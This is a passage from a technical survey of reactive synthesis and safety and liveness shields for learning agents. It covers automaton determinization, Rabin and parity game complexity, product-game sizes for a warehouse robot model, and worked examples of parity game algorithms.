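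Safra trees need only moderately more bits than subsets. For ten states, 57 bits are enough to number all of Piterman's trees, compared with ten bits for the subsets. But the trees are difficult to update. Whether a state remains in a node depends on whether an older sibling has reached the same state and whether an ancestor has just removed its descendants. The node's new name depends on how many smaller names have disappeared. Most new bits therefore depend on many old ones, and the diagrams have few repeated parts to share. *Determinization of Büchi Automata* (2019) calls the trees "challenging to deal with in implementations". Listing the trees one by one takes memory proportional to their number.

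### Counting visits instead of building trees

Kupferman and Vardi proposed a procedure in 2005 that avoids building Safra trees. It searches directly among controllers up to a certain size. Piterman notes that the theory still relies on Safra's construction for the size at which the search can stop. With Piterman's trees, the complexity of the procedure is (2 · n^n · n!)^(2n), which is about 6 × 10^58 for n = 5.

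Bounded synthesis, which Schewe and Finkbeiner introduced in 2007, turns the same idea into a series of safety games. It starts from a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for the negated formula. A play satisfies the original formula exactly when no run of this automaton accepts, so every run must visit accepting states only finitely often. Bounded synthesis fixes a number k and imposes the stronger requirement that no run visit accepting states more than k times, which is a safety property.

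A deterministic automaton needs only counters to check that no run of the nondeterministic automaton visits accepting states more than k times. For each state of the nondeterministic automaton, it stores the largest number of accepting visits on any run ending there, or a marker if no run ends there. On each input, a state's new counter is the maximum over its predecessors' counters, plus one if the state is accepting. If a counter exceeds k, the controller has lost. With m states, there are at most (k + 2)^m combinations of counters. For m = 10 and k = 3, that is about 9.8 million, compared with 7 × 10^16 for Piterman's trees. The simple update also suits symbolic data structures.

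If the safety game has no winning strategy, the tool increases k and tries again. For G F a, the negated formula means that the robot eventually stays away from A forever. The counter measures how long the robot has been away, so the bound k turns the liveness goal into a requirement to visit A in every k consecutive moments.

A small k makes the game easy, but the shield then blocks an agent that would have visited A a little later. That restriction does not matter to someone who needs only one controller. A large k increases the number of counter combinations again. The doubly exponential lower bound for LTL synthesis also applies here, so on some formulas every successful k leads to an enormous game.

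### Translating the formula directly

The other main approach skips the Büchi automaton and uses the structure of the formula. *One Theorem to Rule Them All* (Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert, 2018) derives translations into several types of automata from a single theorem.

The formula G(r → F a) requires every request r to be followed by a visit to A. If the robot visits A infinitely often, F a is true at every moment and the formula holds. If the visits eventually stop, F a is false from then on, so the formula holds only if at some point no request is open and none arrives afterwards. A small deterministic automaton can check each case.

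The theorem applies this kind of reasoning to all of LTL. Its construction enumerates every guess about which "eventually" and "until" subformulas hold infinitely often, and which "always" subformulas hold from some moment on. For each guess, it replaces these subformulas with "true", "false" or a simpler operator, and a deterministic automaton checks what remains. Further automata check the guess itself, and the final automaton runs all of them in parallel. For a formula of length n, this final automaton is a deterministic Rabin automaton with 2^(2^O(n)) states and one Rabin pair for each of the at most 2^n guesses.

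The worst case is as bad as before. The practical advantage is that the states consist of formulas describing what still has to happen, so a tool can simplify the formulas and merge states whose formulas are equivalent by propositional logic. Owl, a software library for translating LTL into automata, uses translations from this family.

A related method produces the parity automata that some shields need. Esparza and others translated LTL into parity automata through limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which make no nondeterministic choices after a certain point. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) extends this method to formulas that can also refer to earlier moments, and shows that its limit-deterministic automata meet the conditions under which converting them to parity automata keeps the size doubly exponential.

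*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spot can split a formula at its outermost "and", "or" and similar operators, translate each part by the method that suits it, and recombine the results. Spot can still use a Safra-based construction for formulas that need it.

### The trade with Rabin automata

If the direct translation produces a Rabin automaton, one could use it in the game without converting it to parity. A Rabin automaton can also be much smaller than a parity automaton. *ω-Automata* (2016) gives an asymptotic upper bound of (1.65n)^n states for determinization into Rabin automata with acceptance on transitions. *Buchi Determinization Made Tighter* (2014) cites a lower bound of (1.64n)^n, so the upper bound is almost optimal. For n = 20, the upper bound is about 2 × 10^30 states, compared with 3 × 10^35 for Schewe's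 parity automaton. However, the Rabin automaton may have 2^n − 1 pairs, which is over a million for n = 20, while the parity automaton has 40 priorities.

The pairs matter because Rabin games are harder to solve than parity games. Emerson and Jutla proved that deciding the winner of a Rabin game is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists only if P = NP. Parity games are the special case in which the pairs form a nested chain, and deciding their winner is in both NP and co-NP.

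The running time of Rabin game algorithms grows mainly with k!, where k is the number of pairs. Piterman and Pnueli's 2006 algorithm takes time m · n^(k+1) · k · k! on a graph with n vertices and m edges. Majumdar, Sağlam and Thejaswini (2024), in *Rabin Games and Colourful Universal Trees*, reduced this to roughly m · n · k!. On a graph of the warehouse's size with three pairs, the bound falls from about 3 × 10^23 steps to 1.1 × 10^10. With ten pairs, the newer bound is 7 × 10^15 steps.

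The factorial remains when a Rabin condition is converted to parity. Piterman states that, for a condition with k pairs, the conversion multiplies the number of states by k² · k!, which is 54 for three pairs and 3,000 for five. Synthesis tools still usually convert to parity or construct a parity automaton from the start. In *Rabin Games Revisited*, Di Stasio and Vardi (2026) suggest that one reason is the factorial in the direct algorithms, and they cite an observation that existing Rabin solvers are not efficient enough in practice. They revive a recursive algorithm implicit in a 1972 proof by Rabin. Storing the results of subproblems removes the explicit factorial from the analysis but introduces an exponential dependence on sets of states. Di Stasio and Vardi present no experiments, and Majumdar, Sağlam and Thejaswini likewise leave open whether solving Rabin games directly would outperform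 conversion to parity.

Until October 2026, there was a strong theoretical reason to think that the factorial was unavoidable. In *Simple and tight complexity lower bounds for solving Rabin games*, Casares, Pilipczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a short proof that no algorithm solves these games in time 2^(o(k log k)) · n^O(1), where o(k log k) means anything that grows more slowly than k log k. Their reduction encodes the problem of finding an ordering of k items that satisfies given constraints. There are k! orderings, and k! grows like 2^(k log k).

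The proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, which is that there is a constant δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of clauses with three entries each.

The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October, with a proof formalized in Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. The lower bound for Rabin games therefore no longer rules anything out. Di Stasio and Vardi, writing the same month, still rely on it to call the dependence on k "essentially unavoidable". A faster Rabin solver may exist, but the refutation does not provide one, because Casares and colleagues reduce constraint problems to games, not games to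 constraint problems. The NP-completeness result still holds because it does not depend on the hypothesis.

The new 3-SAT algorithms have no practical effect on synthesis either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the refutation will never lead to anything faster than conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical solvers.

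### Automata that may keep some guesses

A good-for-games automaton can be used in a game even if it is nondeterministic, because a strategy can resolve its choices without knowing the future. The game with the robot that steps aside shows that the two-state automaton for F G a lacks this property. Checking whether an automaton has the property can be difficult. *Checking History-Determinism is NP-hard for Parity Automata* (2023) proves that a closely related property is NP-hard to check.

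More guesses are acceptable if the environment is random. The automaton for F G a is limit-deterministic because it can choose when to move from p to q but has no choices after that. Suppose the person makes the robot step aside with probability 1/10 at each moment until it has happened once. This eventually happens with probability 1, so the controller can wait for it and then move to q, and the automaton accepts. Against an adversary, this strategy fails because the person can hold back the interruption forever.

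The example reflects a general fact about finite Markov decision processes. Under a controller with finite memory, the process settles with probability 1 into a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The automaton can wait until then to guess, but in a game against an adversary, the play may never settle.

Automata whose guesses do no harm in any Markov decision process are called good-for-MDPs. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that these include all good-for-games automata and the most widespread class of limit-deterministic ones. They use good-for-MDPs automata to turn an omega-regular objective into rewards for a learning agent that has no model of its environment. Under a plain translation the rewards arrive very late, so Hahn and colleagues reshape them to shorten training. Such automata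 could also serve a probabilistic shield, but a shield that must hold however the person walks needs a deterministic or good-for-games automaton. The saving is limited in any case, because translating LTL into limit-deterministic automata is also doubly exponential in the worst case, as Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert point out.

### How large are the automata for ordinary requirements?

Common requirements lead to very small automata. The sizes below are for deterministic automata drawn by hand, with priorities on states, and they count the error state if there is one. W means "weak until".

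| Requirement | Formula | States | Obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p never happens | G ¬p | 2 | yes |
| p happens at some point | F p | 2 | yes |
| p does not happen before s | ¬p W s | 3 | yes |
| p holds during at most two separate periods | ¬p W (p W (¬p W (p W G ¬p))) | 6 | yes |
| every p is followed by s | G(p → F s) | 2 | no |
| k stations each recur | G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₖ | k + 1 | no |
| if r recurs, a recurs | G F r → G F a | 3 | no |

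An obligation combines safety properties and properties that a finite prefix can establish, such as F p, using "and", "or" and "not". For obligations, the subset construction is enough to make the automaton deterministic, the smallest deterministic automaton is easy to compute, and the resulting game takes linear time to solve.

Duret-Lutz and colleagues count 40 obligations among the 55 patterns in a widely used 1998 catalogue by Dwyer and others, and at least 262 among 959 specifications from the synthesis competition. One of their examples, G(i₁ ∨ X i₂) ↔ G o, has a deterministic automaton with six states. Version 2.15 of Spot translates obligations directly into decision diagrams. The researchers measured its running times on 494 formulas, but not the automaton sizes. Version 2.15 was substantially faster than the previous version, and guaranteeing the smallest automaton added almost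 no time.

This improvement does not cover the requirements that distinguish a liveness shield from a safety shield, such as "visit A infinitely often" and "answer every request", because they are not obligations. The automaton for each such requirement is tiny, but a specification usually combines several. For ten requirements of the form G(pᵢ → F sᵢ), a deterministic automaton must track which requests are open. There are 2^10 possible sets of open requests, so it needs at least 1,024 states, although an automaton for any one of the requirements needs only two.

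Spot's synthesis tool can avoid this growth when groups of requirements concern different outputs, by solving a separate game for each group. A warehouse robot's requirements can't be split this way, because the same movements have to serve every request.

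## What does combining the automaton with an environment model cost?

The deterministic automaton keeps track of the specification, and the environment model describes what can happen next. The product game runs both at once. Each position is a pair (v, q), where v is a vertex of the model and q is a state of the automaton. The owner of v chooses an edge to some vertex v′. The automaton then reads which basic statements hold at v′ and moves to the only possible next state, q′, and play continues from (v′, q′). This edge of the product game has the same priority as the automaton's transition.

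If the model has n vertices and m edges, and the automaton has s states and d priorities, the product has at most n · s positions, m · s edges and d priorities. Because the automaton is deterministic, the product contains at most one copy of each model edge per automaton state.

The hand-drawn automaton for the warehouse task has four states. Two states, "waiting for A" and "waiting for B", are enough if the priorities are on transitions and the designer marks collisions as lost positions in the model. The transition that completes a round has priority 2, and all others have priority 1. Combining this automaton with the model increases the number of positions from 20,000 to 40,000 and the number of edges from 92,000 to at most 184,000. A tool can save a little by generating only the pairs of position and automaton state that a play can reach. This leaves out the 400 pairs in which the robot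 stands at the station it is waiting for, unless the play starts in one of them.

Building the product takes time proportional to its size, so this step is fast compared with solving the game. But the resulting game is larger and can take longer to solve. The classical Büchi algorithm's bound is the number of edges times the number of vertices, so an automaton with two states raises it from 1.84 billion steps to 7.36 billion.

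### How the model grows

A second person on the warehouse floor multiplies the number of positions by 100. If both people move in the same turn, the model has 2 million positions and the product has 4 million. The number of model edges grows even faster, to 25.76 million, because the environment now chooses a pair of moves. Giving each person a separate turn increases the model's positions to 3 million but reduces its edges to 13.8 million.

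| People on the floor | Positions in the model | Positions in the product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 3 | 200 million | 400 million |
| 4 | 20 billion | 40 billion |

Designers describe such a graph in a short program with variables for the robot's cell, each person's cell and the turn, and a tool expands the program into the graph. Each extra person adds one variable. A model with k variables of b values each has b^k states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the graph can still take time exponential in the length of the program. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give this growth as the reason why shields computed ahead of time suit only small environments. The warehouse model passes 10 billion states with the fourth person. According to the survey by Koenighofer and colleagues,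 the best shielding methods handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

These algorithms all require a finite model, so continuous quantities are usually divided into a grid. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions are described by six variables. Dividing each variable's range into 50 intervals produces 50^6, or about 1.6 × 10^10, grid cells. Storing one byte per cell, enough to mark which of eight actions are allowed, takes 15.6 gigabytes. Halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 64.

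Dividing the state space into a grid can also destroy a liveness guarantee that holds in reality. Suppose the cells are one metre wide and the robot advances 0.3 metres per step. The model records only the cell, so a step east may lead to the next cell or leave the robot where it is. If an adversary chooses the outcome, it can keep the robot in one cell forever, although the real robot leaves after at most four steps. If the outcome is random, the robot leaves with probability 1 in the model, even when a wall down the middle of the cell blocks the real robot. Anand and colleagues conclude that an abstraction for shielding has to overestimate the possible behaviour for safety and underestimate it for liveness, and they leave the construction to future work. They applied their liveness shield to a simulated lunar lander by dividing its continuous state space into a grid. The baseline agent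 landed safely but not necessarily on the pad, and the shield added the pad as a recurring goal.

### Several objectives at once

Each additional objective adds an automaton, and running the automata in parallel multiplies their numbers of states. Ten two-state automata for requests and answers have 2^10 = 1,024 combined states, so combining them with the warehouse model increases its 20,000 positions to 20.48 million.

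Combining acceptance conditions can also add states to the automaton. Suppose the robot must visit A infinitely often and also recharge infinitely often. Each requirement alone needs only one automaton state, with priority 2 when the event happens and 1 otherwise. In the product, a visit to A produces the pair (2, 1) and a recharge produces (1, 2), but a parity game needs a single number for each pair. A play in which only visits to A recur must lose, so (2, 1) needs an odd number, and so does (1, 2) for the same reason. But then a play in which both events recur also loses, because its highest recurring number is odd, even though it satisfies both requirements. The automaton therefore needs an extra state to record which event is due next.

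Anand and colleagues avoid this conversion in their shields by computing a strategy template for each parity objective and then merging the templates. A strategy template is a set of local conditions on edges that describes many winning strategies at once. However, all the objectives must refer to the same graph, so any memory that one objective needs still enlarges the game for the others.

### Adversary, chance or both

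Whether an opponent or chance moves the person affects how hard the product is to solve, but not its size. If an opponent moves the person, the product is a parity game. If chance does, with known probabilities, the product is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a parity objective, and an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the controller can satisfy the objective almost surely (with probability 1).

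The algorithm looks for end components. An end component is a set of states with some of their actions. These actions never lead out of the set, and they can take the controller from any state in it to any other. With probability 1, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a play form an end component. A controller that keeps choosing at random among a component's actions visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1, so it wins there if the component's highest priority is even. If that priority is odd, the algorithm removes the states that have it and searches the rest for smaller components. Finally, it computes the states from which the controller can reach a winning component with probability 1.

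In the warehouse, suppose that each of the person's possible moves, including staying put, has positive probability at every step. The 19,440 positions from which the robot can avoid a collision then form a single end component. From any of them, the robot can avoid collisions forever and, with probability 1, visit both A and B infinitely often. An adversary could prevent these visits by standing on A forever, but a randomly moving person stays there forever with probability 0.

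This result depends only on which moves are possible, so the designer does not have to estimate their probabilities. Anand and colleagues also need only the graph. But the guarantee does not limit how long the robot may wait. If the person leaves A with probability one in a million at each step, the robot waits a million steps on average. Anand and colleagues point out that in a suitable connected region, an agent that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the objective almost surely without a shield. In their grid worlds, such an agent wandered and rarely reached the goal region.

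If the controller cannot win with probability 1, it must maximize the probability of reaching a winning component. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou explain in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* that MDP solvers concentrate on computing reachability probabilities because of this reduction to reachability. The actual probabilities matter here, and errors in them carry over to the result.

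Some environments have to be modeled with both an adversary and chance. If the robot's wheels slip in one step out of twenty and the person may do anything, the product is a stochastic parity game.

| What moves the environment | Problem to solve | Strongest guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Parity game | Holds however the person walks |
| Chance | MDP with a parity objective | Holds with probability 1 if the person walks at random |
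| Both | Stochastic parity game | Holds with probability 1 however the person walks, if slips are random |

The decision problem for stochastic parity games is in both NP and co-NP, as it is for ordinary parity games. One way to find where Even wins almost surely is to replace each random choice with a small game between the two players, which produces an ordinary parity game. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, note that this game can be larger than the original by a factor proportional to the highest priority.

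Computing exact winning probabilities takes more work. Strategy iteration fixes a strategy for Even, which leaves an MDP for Odd. It solves that MDP, uses the solution to improve Even's strategy, and repeats. Phalakarn and Hasuo cite an experiment in which solving the MDPs took more than half of the running time. Their algorithm instead maintains a lower and an upper bound on the winning probability at each state and narrows the gap between them. They prove that the bounds converge but report no running times.

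Berthon and colleagues translate the whole problem into a game of reaching a target. Each visit to an even priority has a small chance of ending the game in a win, and each visit to an odd one has a small chance of ending it in a loss. The chance is larger for more important priorities. The translation takes polynomial time, but they consider it unlikely to be very efficient in practice because it uses extreme probabilities.

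### When the shield cannot observe everything

So far, the shield has had access to the exact position in the game. If the robot's sensors reach only three cells, the shield must instead track the set of cells where the person might be. There are 2^100 (about 10^30) such sets for each position of the robot. Most never arise, because the person's possible locations spread outwards from the last sighting in a regular way, but the worst case is now exponential in the number of states.

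Adding probabilities makes the model a partially observable MDP. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, computing policies for such models is hard or even undecidable (no algorithm solves every case). A designer can still compute a conservative shield, which blocks all unsafe actions but also some safe ones.

Missing observations can also weaken a shield that passed every formal check. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shielded a robot that detects obstacles with a limited number of laser beams. With the full shield, an agent without laser readings still collided in about 1% of runs. They attribute these collisions to partial observation and say more beams would prevent them.

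### Representing or removing positions

Binary decision diagrams can store game positions as well as automaton states. Each position in the warehouse product takes 18 bits, with eight for the robot's cell, eight for the person's cell, one for the turn and one for the automaton. The attractor computation works on Boolean functions of these bits and can add thousands of positions in one operation.

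The savings depend on the order in which the diagram tests the bits. Checking whether the robot and person share a cell means comparing two eight-bit numbers. If the order alternates between the two numbers, the diagram has 26 nodes. If all of the robot's bits come first, the diagram has 767 nodes, because it needs a separate node for each of the 256 values of the robot's number before it tests the person's bits. For 20-bit numbers, the counts are 62 and about 3.1 million. Some functions, such as the middle bits of a product of two binary numbers, need exponentially large diagrams in every order, so the diagrams can become too large to use when a physical model multiplies variables.

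Another remedy is to leave out whatever the specification does not mention. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that a collision shield for a delivery drone can leave out the temperature and the drone's destination. A shield that guarantees progress must include the destination because its specification refers to it. It may also have to include the battery level if an empty battery would prevent arrival. Tracking 50 battery levels multiplies the number of positions by 50.

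A coarser model can overestimate the reachable states, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that this can make a shield so restrictive that the agent cannot explore properly or find its best policy.

A designer can also split the problem. With two people on the floor, one shield could handle each person, and the robot could choose among the actions that both shields allow. Solving two games of 20,000 positions takes much less computation than solving one of 2 million, but the combination can fail. Suppose the robot is in a corner and each person stands two cells away along a different wall. Each shield allows the robot to stay, because the robot can escape from either person alone. If both people then step next to the robot, each shield allows only the move into the cell of the person it doesn't handle, so no action is allowed by both. Solving the joint game would have shown that the earlier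 position was already lost.

The same problem affects progress goals. Two shields may each steer the robot towards a station and block each other's moves. Anand and colleagues resolve such conflicts when they merge strategy templates, but their guarantee holds only while the play stays in the combined winning region. They argue that in many robotic tasks every safe position already lies in this region, because a robot can usually retrace its path. In such tasks, adding a station does not make any safe position losing. A warehouse with one-way doors would not have this property.

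### Specifications over numbers

A grid divides space evenly, even where the specification treats neighbouring cells the same. LTL modulo theories extends LTL by allowing comparisons between numbers, such as y ≤ x, in place of true-or-false variables. The comparisons in the specification then determine the divisions.

Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, give an example in which the environment chooses an integer x at each moment and the controller answers with an integer y. If x is below 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be at most x. The specification contains three comparisons: x < 2, y > 1 and y ≤ x. Although x has infinitely many possible values, they differ only in which combinations of true and false the controller can produce:

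- If x is 1, the controller can make exactly one of y > 1 and y ≤ x true.
- If x is 0 or less, it can also make both false.
- If x is 2 or more, it can make either or both true.

Three classes therefore replace all the integers, and an ordinary LTL tool can synthesize a controller that reads the class and chooses a combination. At run time, one component finds the class of x, the controller picks the combination, and another component computes a suitable y. A general solver could compute y, but it might not finish in time or might return different answers for the same input, so Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez generate fixed functions in advance.

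The method works for number systems in which an algorithm can decide formulas of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, …". The computation it needs depends on the number of comparisons rather than the number of grid cells. With k comparisons, there are 2^k combinations of true and false results, and up to 2^(2^k) sets of combinations that might describe a class. Three comparisons give 256 sets and five give 4.3 billion, although usually few correspond to actual inputs. The resulting Boolean formula then goes through translation, determinization and game solving as before.

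*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) builds two kinds of shield in this way. The first follows a single controller and accepts any number from the agent that satisfies the same comparisons as the controller's choice. The second uses the whole winning region and accepts every safe number, so it interferes less but takes longer to compute. On 13 specifications from earlier work, the shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce a final output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the earlier method.

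A designer can speed up the construction by dropping classes that leave the controller more options than another class does. In the integer example, the shield may treat every x below 2 as 1. The shield stays safe, but it may then reject y = 1 when x is 0, even if no earlier requirement forbids it.

There are fewer options for liveness because the correctness proof for the winning-region shield covers only safety specifications. Rodríguez and colleagues also warn that computing the winning region may not terminate, especially for liveness.

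Kim and colleagues use a related method for a robot with 30 continuous inputs, including 23 laser readings, for which a grid with 50 cells per input would have about 10^51 cells. They check in advance that the shield will always have a safe action. This check becomes undecidable in general if the specification can refer to earlier values of numerical variables, as in "y must exceed the previous x". They identify a decidable fragment where the current state and action determine the next values the specification needs.

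Their shield also prevents the robot from repeating an action in the same small region within a fixed number of steps. This helped robots that had started to oscillate in front of obstacles. For one well-trained agent, the share of successful runs rose from 87% with collision avoidance alone to 90% with both rules. The rule is a safety property and does not guarantee that the robot reaches its goal. Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a safe alternative action as an open problem for real-time use.

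### Looking only a few steps ahead

A shield can avoid building the full model by examining only the near future while the agent runs. Könighofer and colleagues describe a service robot in a corridor that has no decision to make until it reaches the end. During the trip, the shield generates the states the robot and everyone else could reach within a fixed number of steps after the next decision. It then applies a risk threshold to each action, as precomputed probabilistic shields do.

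The size of this local model does not depend on the size of the building. Within five moves, the robot and the person can each reach at most 61 cells of an open floor, so there are at most 3,721 combinations of their locations. The full model of a floor with 1,000 by 1,000 cells has 2 × 10^12 positions. A second person raises the local limit to 226,981 combinations, and longer horizons increase it further.

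Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on the computation time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait for an answer. In most of their experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one, so the shield has to keep computing after training ends.

Games with frequent decisions leave little time for look-ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a shield for Atari games that queries a simulator and has substantial overhead even with a horizon of five steps. Another method looks 15 steps ahead using a simplified learned model, but the model's errors accumulate over longer horizons.

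If the horizon is too short, the shield can miss a violation that is already unavoidable. In the water tank, opening the valve at 94 litres can raise the level to 100 in three seconds, above the safe maximum of 99. A shield that looks only two seconds ahead permits this, because the level is at most 98 by then.

For safety objectives, a designer can close this gap by requiring every look-ahead to end in a state from which a known backup controller stays safe forever. The finite computation then only has to check the steps up to that state, because the backup controller's guarantee covers the rest.

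A shield cannot guarantee progress by checking only the next few steps. Suppose station B is eight moves away and one of the robot's two options leads through a one-way door that cuts it off from B. With a horizon of five moves, the shield finds no visit to B under either option, so it cannot distinguish a delay from a permanent loss. Even if it found a visit within the horizon, that would not show that the robot can return to B later. In a game with n positions, a player who can force a visit to a target can do so within n moves. A horizon of n is therefore enough to determine whether a visit can be forced, but searching that far generally means exploring the whole model.

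The equations for winning probabilities have the same limitation. The usual local rule determines a state's value from the values of its successors. Suppose the robot must move back and forth between two cells forever. The rule requires only that both cells have the same value, so 0 and 1 both satisfy it. The correct value is 1 if the highest priority on the loop is even and 0 if it is odd. Phalakarn and Hasuo therefore run a global computation in each round of their algorithm to find the states where one player wins almost surely. A local shield can use the results of such a computation if they are stored in advance, for example as a table of which positions can still reach each station. But the table must account for everything that could block the way, including the people on the floor.

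## How do the quasi-polynomial parity game algorithms of 2017 work?

Before 2017, the known time bounds for solving a parity game with n vertices and d priorities had d in the exponent, except for a bound of roughly n^√n, which helps only when d is very large. In 2017, Calude, Jain and colleagues replaced d in the exponent with log₂ d in *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time*.

### Zielonka's recursion on five vertices

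Zielonka's 1998 recursive algorithm builds on an earlier one by McNaughton and repeatedly computes attractors. The following game has five vertices, each named after its priority.

| Vertex | Who moves | Edges lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Odd | 5, 6 |
| 3 | Even | 4, 6 |
| 4 | Odd | 3 |
| 5 | Even | 2 |
| 6 | Odd | 3, 5 |

The highest priority is 6, which is good for Even, so the algorithm starts there:

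1. Compute Even's attractor to vertex 6. It contains 3, because Even can move from 3 to 6, and 4, because Odd's only edge from 4 leads to 3. Vertex 2 stays out, since Odd can move to 5 instead.
2. Solve the rest, {2, 5}, with a recursive call. The highest priority is now 5, and the play cannot avoid it, so Odd wins from both vertices.
3. Compute Odd's attractor to {2, 5} in the whole game. This adds vertex 6, from which Odd can move to 5. Odd wins from 2, 5 and 6, and the algorithm removes them.
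4. Repeat on {3, 4}. The highest priority is 4, and the play cannot avoid it either, so Even wins from both vertices.

In step 1, Even's winning move at 3 is to 4. The edge from 3 to 6 looks attractive for Even, but Odd wins from 6.

Odd's win in step 2 carries over to the whole game because Even cannot leave {2, 5}. Any Even vertex there with an edge into Even's attractor would itself belong to the attractor. The algorithm stops when a recursive call finds no vertex from which Odd wins, and Even then wins from all remaining vertices. If the play enters the attractor infinitely often, Even wins by forcing a visit to the highest priority each time. Otherwise, the play eventually stays in the subgame, where Even also wins.

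Each recursive call handles one priority fewer, so the recursion is at most d levels deep. Each round except the last removes at least one vertex, so a call can make about n further calls. This gives a bound of roughly n^d (Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues, 2022, *A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*).

### Small progress measures

Jurdziński's non-recursive algorithm from 2000 labels every vertex with one counter for each odd priority, ordered from the highest priority to the lowest. Roughly, each counter limits how many more times the play may visit its priority before a higher one occurs.

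An edge from v to u, where v has priority p, is valid if the label of v is at least as large as that of u, and strictly larger if p is odd. The labels are compared from left to right, as in a dictionary, ignoring the counters for priorities below p. Each of Even's vertices must have at least one valid outgoing edge, and all outgoing edges from Odd's vertices must be valid.

If Even always follows an edge that satisfies the condition, no loop can have an odd highest priority, because going once around such a loop would make the shortened label strictly smaller than itself. Such a labelling, called a progress measure, therefore proves that Even wins.

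To find a labelling that satisfies the condition, the algorithm sets all counters to 0 and raises a vertex's label whenever that vertex violates the condition. In the five-vertex game, each label has a counter for priority 5 and one for priority 3. The label of vertex 3 rises to (0, 1), and vertex 3 then satisfies the condition through its edge to vertex 4, whose label stays at (0, 0). The label of vertex 5 must exceed that of vertex 2 in the first counter, so it rises to (1, 0). The label of vertex 2 must be at least as large as that of vertex 5, so it also rises to (1, 0), and the label of vertex 5 has to rise again.

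No counter needs to exceed the number of vertices with its priority, which is 1 here. The next increase therefore raises vertex 5 to a special top value, which means Even cannot win from there. Vertices 2 and 6 then get the top value too, because Odd can move from either to 5. Vertices 3 and 4 keep their finite labels, so the result agrees with Zielonka's algorithm.

Each label has d/2 counters with up to about n values each, so there are roughly n^(d/2) labels. A vertex's label can only rise, so it can change at most roughly n^(d/2) times. In *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games*, Jurdziński and Lazić (2017) give the running time as n^(d/2 + O(1)) and credit Schewe with reducing it to n^(d/3 + O(1)). In a game with a million vertices, adding two priorities multiplies the bound for Zielonka's algorithm by 10^12 and the bound for small progress measures by 10^6.

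### Recognising a win after finitely many moves

A single attractor computation would solve the game if Even had a target to reach in finitely many moves. Calude and colleagues derive such a target from the fact that the winner always has a positional winning strategy.

Suppose Even follows a positional winning strategy and the play returns to an earlier vertex. The highest priority on this loop must be even, because otherwise Odd could repeat the same moves forever and win. The same argument applies to Odd's winning strategies, so the parity of the highest priority on the first loop would show who wins.

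Detecting the first loop requires storing the visited vertices, which takes about n · log n bits, or about n^n possible memory states. The 2017 algorithm uses only about log n · log d bits, so it may detect a loop long after the play has completed it.

Its memory summarizes the play in slots numbered from 0. If slot i is filled, the play has visited a sequence of 2^i vertices, in order but not necessarily consecutively. The highest priority from each of these vertices to the next, including both, is even. The slot stores only the highest priority that has occurred from the last vertex of the sequence onward.

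A sequence of more than n vertices must contain some vertex twice. The algorithm therefore declares Even the winner as soon as it fills a slot i with 2^i > n. For five vertices this is slot 3, which represents eight vertices. (Calude and colleagues require 2^i > 2n because in their games either player may have to move from the same vertex.)

When the play reaches a vertex of priority p, the algorithm finds the highest slot where either of two rules applies. It writes p into this slot and empties all lower ones. If there is no such slot, the summary stays the same.

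- *Carry:* p is even, all lower slots contain even numbers, and the slot itself is empty or contains an odd number.
- *Overwrite:* the slot contains a number smaller than p.

The carry rule works like adding 1 to a binary number. It joins the sequences from all lower slots and appends the new vertex, so that sequences of 1, 2 and 4 vertices become a single sequence of 8. The overwrite rule records that a higher priority has occurred since a sequence ended. If that priority is odd, the sequence cannot be extended for now.

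The table follows a play of the five-vertex game from vertex 2.

| Vertex | Slot 3 | Slot 2 | Slot 1 | Slot 0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | – | 2 | carry into slot 0 |
| 6 | – | – | 6 | – | carry: sequence 2, 6 |
| 3 | – | – | 6 | – | no change |
| 4 | – | – | 6 | 4 | carry into slot 0 |
| 3 | – | – | 6 | 4 | no change |
| 6 | – | 6 | – | – | carry: sequence 2, 6, 4, 6 |
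| 5 | – | 6 | – | – | no change |
| 2 | – | 6 | – | 2 | carry into slot 0 |
| 5 | – | 6 | – | 5 | overwrite: 5 replaces 2 |
| 2 | – | 6 | – | 2 | carry: new sequence replaces the blocked one |
| 6 | – | 6 | 6 | – | carry: sequence 2, 6 |

After the sixth vertex, the play has already completed a loop from 6 to 6 with an even highest priority. The summary contains no vertex names, so the algorithm cannot detect the loop and has to keep going. If the play continues with 3, 4, 3 and 6, the last move fills slot 3 and Even wins.

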